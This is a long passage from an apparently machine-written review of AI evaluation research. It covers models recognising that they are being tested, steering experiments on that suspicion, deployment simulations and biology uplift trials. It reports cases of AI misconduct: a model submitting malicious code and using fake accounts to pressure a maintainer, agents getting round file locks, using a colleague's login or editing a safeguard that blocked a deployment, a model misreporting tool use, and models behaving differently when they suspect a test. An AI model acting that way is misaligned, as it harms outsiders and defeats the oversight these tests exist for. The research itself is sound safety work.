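The models still easily recognised the sabotage scenarios, which were run in the same simulation, and often explained that the situation was more sensitive and had higher stakes than the real sessions. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, because many of the situations that worry safety researchers have not yet come up in ordinary use. They add that suspicion caused by the task matters less if the task would look just as suspicious in real use, since the model would then behave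 the same way in both.

Across all scenarios, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. These counts include passing remarks, and the models often went on to treat the task as real. The preview's lower rate doesn't show that it recognised fewer tests. When asked to identify tests, it was no worse than Sonnet 4.5, and in some settings it was 2 to 3 points better. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but Souly and colleagues couldn't read its reasoning.

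The counts also depend on a feature of Petri that lets the model playing the user rewind a conversation and try again. That model often rewinds after suspicion appears in the tested model's replies, so the final version of a conversation contains fewer mentions than the earlier attempts. Souly and colleagues report the final version, any version and the average over versions separately.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but the ones that people reviewed were all false alarms. This is decent evidence that the models would not sabotage research whenever they could. It is much weaker evidence that they would not do so when confident that nobody was watching, as the researchers acknowledge.

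### Whether recognition changes conduct

A test that a model can recognise is still valid if the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises the test. The simplest way to check is to compare the model's behaviour in episodes where it wrote that it suspected a test with its behaviour in episodes where it didn't.

Alt (2026) did this for robot control in *SayDo*. Its 11 tasks each pair an ordinary instruction with a hazard in the scene, such as a request to put away samples when one of them is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is for reagents. Each task comes in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. Across six models, the share of hazardous episodes with an unsafe action rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator, and the increase came entirely from the three open-weight models.

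DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the three open-weight models, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it voiced suspicion that it was being tested and in 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they voiced suspicion. Alt nevertheless sees no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, DeepSeek reasoned that it was in a simulated test where the right answer might be to refuse, decided that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured bleach into hydrochloric acid.

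The 15-point gap doesn't show that suspicion made the model more careful, because something else, most obviously the setting, could have affected both suspicion and safety. Models suspected a test in 19% of the episodes that called for a single answer but in only 6% of those with step-by-step control, where they were also more often unsafe. Suppose a model is unsafe in 20% of 440 single-answer episodes and 60% of 220 control episodes, whether or not it suspects a test. It voices suspicion in 30% of the first group and 10% of the second. Pooling the episodes gives an unsafe rate of 26% with suspicion and 36% without. Suspicion has no effect in this example, yet the gap is two-thirds as large as DeepSeek's. Comparing episodes of the same task in the same setting would remove this problem, though small differences between runs could still matter.

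#### Experiments on the suspicion itself

To show that suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary the suspicion while keeping the task the same. Abdelnabi and Salem (*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, 2025) trained a probe on passages in which a model's reasoning mentioned a test. They then edited the model's weights along the direction the probe found, to make such reasoning more or less common. They gave the edited models 150 harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from Stanford University. The table shows the share of tasks each model carried out.

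| Model | Suspicion reduced | Unedited | Suspicion increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.3% | 12.0% | 27.5% |

Qwen3 became twice as likely to do harm when the edit suppressed its suspicion, which fits the usual worry that models behave better when they suspect a test. The other two models did more harm when they were more suspicious, perhaps because they assumed their actions would have no consequences. Unedited models also carried out more of the tasks when the institution was an invented "Test University".

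For QwQ, the correlation and the experiment gave opposite results. On another set of harmful requests, the unedited model complied in 16.4% of cases when it voiced suspicion and 38.8% when it didn't. Abdelnabi and Salem think this is because the requests that raised no suspicion were less harmful, rather than because suspicion made the model safer.

The edited direction may represent more than the model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) cites one study in which such directions overlapped with those for the user's intent, and another in which unrelated directions suppressed talk of tests just as well. So Qwen3's jump might be partly a side effect of the edit.

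Other experiments found effects of different sizes. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, in which the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more when researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. Donnelly and colleagues cite a training experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, in which models that had learned how evaluations are designed scored as safer, even when they didn't mention a test. They also cite Knecht and colleagues (2026), who added or removed statements of suspicion in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers.

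Some of the disagreement may come from treating all suspicion of a test alike. Zhuang and Aranguri ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests. The model refused 35% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 43% when it suspected a test of its abilities, and 80% when it suspected a test of its safety. They then inserted a sentence expressing one suspicion or the other into reasoning that hadn't mentioned a test. The largest contrast they highlight was 22 points, but their results section and discussion give opposite directions for it. The experiment suggests that the kind of suspicion matters, but until someone resolves the contradiction, it can't confirm that suspecting a safety test makes the model refuse more.

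#### Better behaviour or better recognition

This uncertainty affects how to interpret improvements between models. In July 2026, during a security test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It described its targets as "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, then built 100 simulated security exercises to measure how often models attack outsiders in this way. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while the later Claude models Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so in 1% or fewer.

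The later models also recognised much more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, but when asked afterwards it identified the purpose 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish this from the suspicion that the surroundings are simulated, which could raise the attack rate rather than lower it. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs but stated in 89% that its tool results were fabricated, so its attack rate on the real internet could be quite different. However, Mythos 5 had called real targets simulated. They conclude that evaluators should count harmful acts in a test as important evidence even if the model believed nothing was real.

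Mythos 5's answers to direct questions also predicted its behaviour poorly. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the original task in a simulation, after adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model increasingly agreed, when asked, that an attack would harm someone and was out of scope, but it attacked in every run when it continued the task.

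### A known answer for unspoken recognition

Researchers who want to detect unspoken recognition of a test need known cases of it. One earlier approach used models trained to add type hints, which are optional annotations, to their Python code whenever they believed they were in a test. *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness* reports that these models also put nearly all of their recognition into words, unless instructed to answer without reasoning.

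To build their model that marks suspected tests with a section sign (§), Donnelly and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models with this habit. They then trained it to keep the sign but stop discussing tests in its reasoning. Telling the model in the system prompt that it was not under evaluation cut the sign to below 1% of replies on every benchmark where they tried it, which suggests that the sign does track whether the model suspects a test.

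They then tested how well three families of detectors, all built on the original model, could predict the sign from activations before it appeared. Each result below is the best variant's median AUC over four benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | How it works | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Measures activations along a fixed direction | 0.66 |
| Jacobian Lens | Translates activations into likely words | 0.72 |
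| Activation Oracle | A second model answers questions about the activations | 0.63 |

Choosing the best variant after seeing the scores makes all three detectors look better than they are, and on one of the four benchmarks none of them clearly beat guessing. A developer therefore couldn't rely on them to rule out that a model recognises tests without ever mentioning them.

However, the sign mostly marks recognition of exams. It appeared in 99.7% of replies to the multiple-choice test MMLU, but in only 5% of replies to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and in none on AgentHarm. A detector tuned to a model's suspicion that its safety is being tested might do badly here and still be useful. The results also come from only one model. Because a sign in the reply already expresses recognition, recognition that leaves no sign in the reply may be harder to find.

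### Making tests harder to recognise

Kissane and colleagues gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases so that it no longer had to invent them. They tested this on five debugging scenarios in which the code can't pass a certain test and the user forbids changing the tests. The realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 cheated didn't change significantly. This could mean that recognising the test wasn't affecting the model's behaviour, or that the transcripts, which still lost about two-thirds of the comparisons, weren't convincing enough to make a difference.

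The same materials hardly helped when the task itself revealed that it was a test. In a scenario where a model learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent this, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and then adding the real materials raised it to 19.3%. It may be impossible to close the gap completely, because Sonnet 4.5 also tended to mistake real conversations for tests if they involved harmful requests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that recognition depended on the plausibility of the task, not the realism of the scenario.

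Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used more computation at each step. Before every message or tool result, Petri drafts four versions, a copy of the tested model criticises each one, and Petri revises them twice. The copy then picks the version that looks most like real use. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Running coding tests inside a real agent harness such as Claude Code also helped, and combining the two methods worked best. The win rate may overstate the gain, because a copy of the tested model both chose the drafts and judged the final transcripts. However, unprompted mentions of a test also generally fell.

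When the tests were made more realistic, the conversations drifted away from what they were supposed to examine. The drift was worst with GPT-5.5, whose criticisms took the test's purpose into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The models also misbehaved in different ways in the more realistic tests. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work, which it had refused when the harm was obvious in the original tests. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps on its own initiative, such as emailing a regulator, because the realistic scenarios seldom gave it a reason to. A change in the measured rate of misconduct therefore can't be attributed only to models recognising the test less often, since the situations they faced had also changed.

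Smaller changes to make tests more realistic have had less effect. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes a generator of realistic user messages that improved the opening of a conversation but not the transcript as a whole. In early versions of SayDo, models often suspected a test when the hazard came immediately, so Alt put one or two harmless jobs before each hazard to make it less conspicuous. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* proposes writing a detailed, coherent description of the simulated world in advance to reduce the suspicion caused by the task.

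Evaluators can start from real situations instead of inventing the whole situation. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) continues real agent sessions from the point where they stopped. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* found that using a new model to replay real conversations gave rates of evaluation awareness much closer to those in actual traffic than traditional tests did.

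## Repeatable tests against realistic ones

A GSM8K score is easy to reproduce because the test leaves out almost everything that varies in real use. Every question is meant to include all the information needed to solve it, the model answers once, and a program marks the answer. Real users forget to mention things, change their minds and correct the model. Their tools fail, and the software around the model changes from week to week.

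A realistic test is a better guide to how a model will behave, but nobody can write down the right answers in advance. People or other models have to judge the results, which adds cost and errors. Some of these tests are also hard to repeat. A maintainer who has reviewed one patch for a bug already knows the bug when the next patch arrives, and someone who has spent eight weeks learning laboratory work is no longer a novice.

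One compromise is to give every model the same opening from a real situation and let each continue from there. The models then share a starting point, even though there is no answer key.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI calls its version of this *deployment simulation*. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how to forecast the rate at which a new model will misbehave in ChatGPT:

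1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Settle the grading instructions and have a grader model label every reply. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast for that behaviour.
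5. After the release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The last step replaces an answer key, but it comes too late to influence the release. Because the prompts are real, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones.

OpenAI tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about tool use. For nine of these, it could compare the forecasts with its usual safety test, a set of hard prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave.

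The table shows four of the comparisons. The rates for real traffic and the simulation are per 100,000 replies, and the last column is the share of hard prompts that got an unsafe reply.

| Behaviour | Models | Real traffic | Simulation | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 24.9 → 15.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% |
| Hate | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 17.8 → 39.0 | 14.3 → 25.1 | 2.1% → 5.7% |
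| Extremism | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% |
| Sexual content | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 | 6.6% → 3.9% |

Among changes of at least 1.5-fold, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where no model gave an unsafe reply, so the test couldn't show a change. In five cases the simulation was right and the hard prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. Two equally good methods would produce a split that lopsided about one time in 16, so the simulation's advantage is likely but not certain. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

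Across 60 pairs of behaviour and model, the forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as 1.5-fold. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a 1.5-fold error means a forecast of 15 or about 7.

#### Where the forecasts failed

A much cheaper forecast is that nothing will change. OpenAI had registered in advance the hypothesis that its simulation would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4. The score for each behaviour was

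$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log q+(N-K)\log(1-q)\right],$$

where $q$ is the forecast rate and $K$ is the number of real replies, out of $N$, that showed the behaviour. A lower score is better. The simulation scored lower for 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average (p = 0.66), so the hypothesis got no support.

This is compatible with the correlation of 0.91. Some behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, and any forecast that ranks the common ones above the rare ones will correlate strongly with the outcome. The previous model's rates also correlate strongly with it.

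The simulation was more useful for larger changes. It beat the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. However, a developer learns which behaviours belong in which group only after the release. The 92% figure has the same limitation, since it counts only changes that turned out to be large.

The history of the forecasts is also a reason for some caution. OpenAI filed the first set before GPT-5.4 came out, improved the simulation after the release, and filed a new set a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It later found errors in the figures for both rival forecasts. One was a mistyped rate for invented facts, 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. In the corrected analysis, the simulation beat rate estimates based on the hard prompts for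 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047), but OpenAI doesn't treat this as confirmation because it made the corrections after the team had seen the outcomes.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. Because the users' messages came from the same period as the real rates, any difference beyond chance had to come from the simulated surroundings. Most of the largest errors had this cause, and without it the worst would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because a developer can fix a simulation more easily than it can predict what users will ask next year.

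#### What the comparison can't reveal

The actual rates come from the same GPT-5 grader that labels the simulated replies, so its mistakes can cancel out. If it misses half of all cases, the forecast and the measured rate can both be 10 per 100,000 when the true rate is 20. False alarms also matter when a behaviour is this rare. The grader flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies for self-harm content, and wrongly flagging one harmless reply in 50,000 would account for more than half of those. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier releases, but a close match between forecast and measured rates is not further evidence that the graders are accurate.

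Rare failures are also out of reach. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose 1% of conversations concern weapons, and the model fails in one in 10,000 of those and never elsewhere, for an overall rate of one in a million. A random sample of a million conversations would include about 10,000 on weapons and should yield one failure, while a sample of a million conversations about weapons should yield 100. Multiplying the failure rate in the weapons sample by 1% estimates the overall rate with far less noise. But someone has to know in advance which conversations are risky, and old conversations may not reveal failures that depend on a new tool.

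The sample also leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

Since then, OpenAI has used the method in release decisions. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both largely cancel. The comparison forecast a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and OpenAI judged that this didn't materially change the model's risk. However, making a realistic test more realistic can make its results hard to compare with earlier ones. OpenAI couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because the simulation had changed too much in the meantime.

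### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT conversations because they are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to share their conversations. Five OpenAI models wrote new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations, and Sheahan and Carroll compared the rates of 19 behaviours in the new replies with the rates in real traffic.

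The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. In the main study, the average error was 2.4-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task, their errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Few people were using ChatGPT as an agent in 2023.

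Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for deceptive and similar behaviours only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but forecasts for concealed uncertainty got about three times worse.

In exchange for this loss of accuracy, anyone can run the same conversations on any model. Sheahan and Carroll did so with 15 models from four developers, using 10,000 conversations and GPT-5.4 as the judge. Their ranking was almost the same as one from Petri, the auditing tool that uses invented scenarios, for the 11 models in both rankings (a rank correlation of 0.97).

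This could mean that everyday conversations reveal how prone a model is to serious misconduct, or that Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults, such as made-up facts. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. If the second is, the score would be a poor measure of severe risks. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too, so this doesn't rule out bias.

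### Simulating the work of agents

An agent's next step depends on files, websites and services that may have changed since the original session, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another model to simulate the tools' responses. In a test on its employees' coding sessions, a judge compared a real continuation with a simulated one, and at first mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the simulating model received the original session, a copy of the code from that day, a store of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

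OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a simulation with 54,218 internal coding tasks, each run on both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misconduct, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and 73 of Sol's. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The gap in flagged runs remained when OpenAI counted only the tasks on which neither model showed this awareness.

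A fixed test showed a larger difference between the same two models. On extremely hard security tasks with a forbidden shortcut planted nearby, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that the improvement was only two- to threefold in more realistic settings. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero on this test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. Astra did cross a boundary in one simulated task, where it was asked to deploy an unreviewed change and edited the safeguard that blocked it.

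#### Continuing someone else's session

Independent researchers lack such internal records. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* starts from SWE-Chat, a public collection of real sessions between programmers and coding agents. One model chooses a natural place to cut a session. Another, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then plays the user and the tools for up to three more exchanges, and steers towards one of three situations:

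- The user asks only questions, and the agent may start editing files anyway.
- The agent's login fails, and a colleague's login is in a nearby file.
- The agent needs to change a file that is locked.

The researchers ran three models from the same 100 starting points in each situation, for 900 audits in all. Depending on the model, agents edited files in response to a question in 6 to 31% of the audits, used the colleague's login in 1 to 6%, and tried to get round the lock in 87 to 94%. A different model had the highest rate in each situation, so a single score for "overeagerness" would have hidden most of the differences.

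An agent might reasonably think a file was locked by mistake. To check this, the researchers repeated the 100 audits with a project rule that forbade changing locked files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer tried to get round the lock, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 audits. This would be hard to check using records of real use, because real users don't repeat the same session with one instruction added.

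The continuations were about as convincing as the sessions they came from. In comparisons with other real sessions, the continuations had a realism win rate of 0.42 and the original sessions had 0.43. Audits that Petri built from scratch had a rate of 0.29. The first two figures come from only ten sessions, but mentions of a possible test were also rare, with five uncertain cases in the 900 audits.

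The percentages aren't estimates of how often agents do these things at work, because the audits steer agents towards opportunities to do them. They can also be too low, because in some runs the agent never came across the colleague's login and the audit counted this as good behaviour. All the openings came from sessions with Claude, which wasn't one of the models tested, and an agent might behave differently when it continues another model's work.

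### Patches that pass and patches that maintainers accept

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real projects but uses tests in place of a maintainer's judgement. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports how maintainers judged 296 patches by five models, the newest of them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects that account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They decided whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

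Most of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR counted the rest as rejected, after a small check in which maintainers would have accepted a failing patch on only one of 27 tasks. The true share of such tasks could be as high as 19%, so the check doesn't contradict the audit in which OpenAI found many tests that reject valid fixes.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68%, although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. On average, the acceptance rate was 34.9 points lower than the test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points lower after it, with a standard error of 2.7 for the adjusted gap. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

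The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline, which has a margin of error of about 13 points because it comes from 47 fixes. A baseline of 55% would shrink the adjusted gap to about 16 points, and one of 81% would widen it to about 30. The tests are clearly more lenient than the maintainers, but the size of the difference is less certain than the standard error suggests.

Maintainers rejected some patches for untidy code or for ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others for breaking other code or failing to fix the bug, which are problems the tests should have caught. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Claude Opus 4, but its code was noticeably lower in quality, so the test results alone would not have shown a difference that matters to maintainers.

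The models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and revises the work, so the study doesn't rule out that the models could have produced acceptable patches. METR also found weak evidence that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference is no longer significant when only models that were the best of their time are included.

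### Biology questions and laboratory work

In 2025 the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Two later studies, one at a computer and one in a laboratory, examined how much such models help beginners.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices problems from eight biology test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between problems with AI and problems with only the internet. Another 47, who could program and had science or engineering backgrounds, typically did one long task under one condition. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four test sets with an expert comparison, novices with AI also beat experts without it.

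The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so some of the models' ability was lost before anyone had to handle laboratory equipment.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training but no instructor or protocols. The AI group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

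The main outcome was success at all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI achieved this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%.

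Other results point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group (p = 0.059), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis added after the trial and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The two studies used different people and tasks. A group that succeeds 55% of the time without AI can't improve more than 1.8-fold, whereas hard exam questions leave far more room for improvement. For these reasons, the results don't show that AI helps three times as much at a computer as in a laboratory. Still, the forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate in the laboratory, and the trial gives little sign of an effect that large.

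Hong and colleagues offer several explanations. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading. The trial can't separate these explanations. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

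The result also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models while the trial was still running, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. Anyone with the question sets can soon rerun them on a new model, but a new trial would need another eight weeks and another group of novices, which would have to be larger if success stayed so rare.

### Which test for which decision

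A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs a fixed test, which is cheap enough to run on both and can reveal small differences when their results are compared item by item. The test doesn't have to be realistic, as long as higher scores usually go with better work. The GPT-5 result in METR's study is a reason to check this occasionally by having people review a sample of the work that passes.

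Simulation is better suited to predicting whether a release will make a common kind of misbehaviour more frequent. The developer should compare the forecast with the old model's actual rate. If they differ greatly, the developer can replay the old model on its own conversations to check whether the simulation reproduces the known rates.

Stress tests for rare and severe harm are still worth running when the forecast failure rate is low, and OpenAI describes its method as a complement to them. Hard prompts are a poor way to estimate how often a failure will occur, but they can prove that it is possible. One clear case of a model helping with a weapon may be enough to delay a release.

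Decisions that depend on what people can do with a model, such as how strictly to limit access to biological knowledge, require a field study. A high score on the question sets can justify precautions in the meantime, because trials take so long that their results always apply to older models.

Field results can also be used to calibrate a cheaper test. The evaluator measures several models both ways, fits a relationship, and uses it to convert the next model's score. OpenAI did this for its hard prompts with

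$$\log q=\alpha\log x+\beta,$$

where $x$ is the share of unsafe replies on the test and $q$ is the rate in real traffic. It fitted the line for each behaviour to three earlier models, and these are the estimates that the simulation beat on six of nine behaviours. Three points barely determine a line, and for extremism all three test scores were zero, which left nothing to fit.

METR's averages could be misused in the same way. After the adjustment, maintainers accepted about 57% as many patches as passed the tests. Applying that ratio to a model that now passes 97% of SWE-bench Verified would predict that maintainers would accept about 55% of its patches. But the ratio comes from models released by late 2025, and newer ones may write tidier code or may have learned the tests' quirks. Having maintainers review 50 of the new model's patches would estimate its acceptance rate directly, with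 a margin of error of at most 14 percentage points, not counting the maintainers' own inconsistency.
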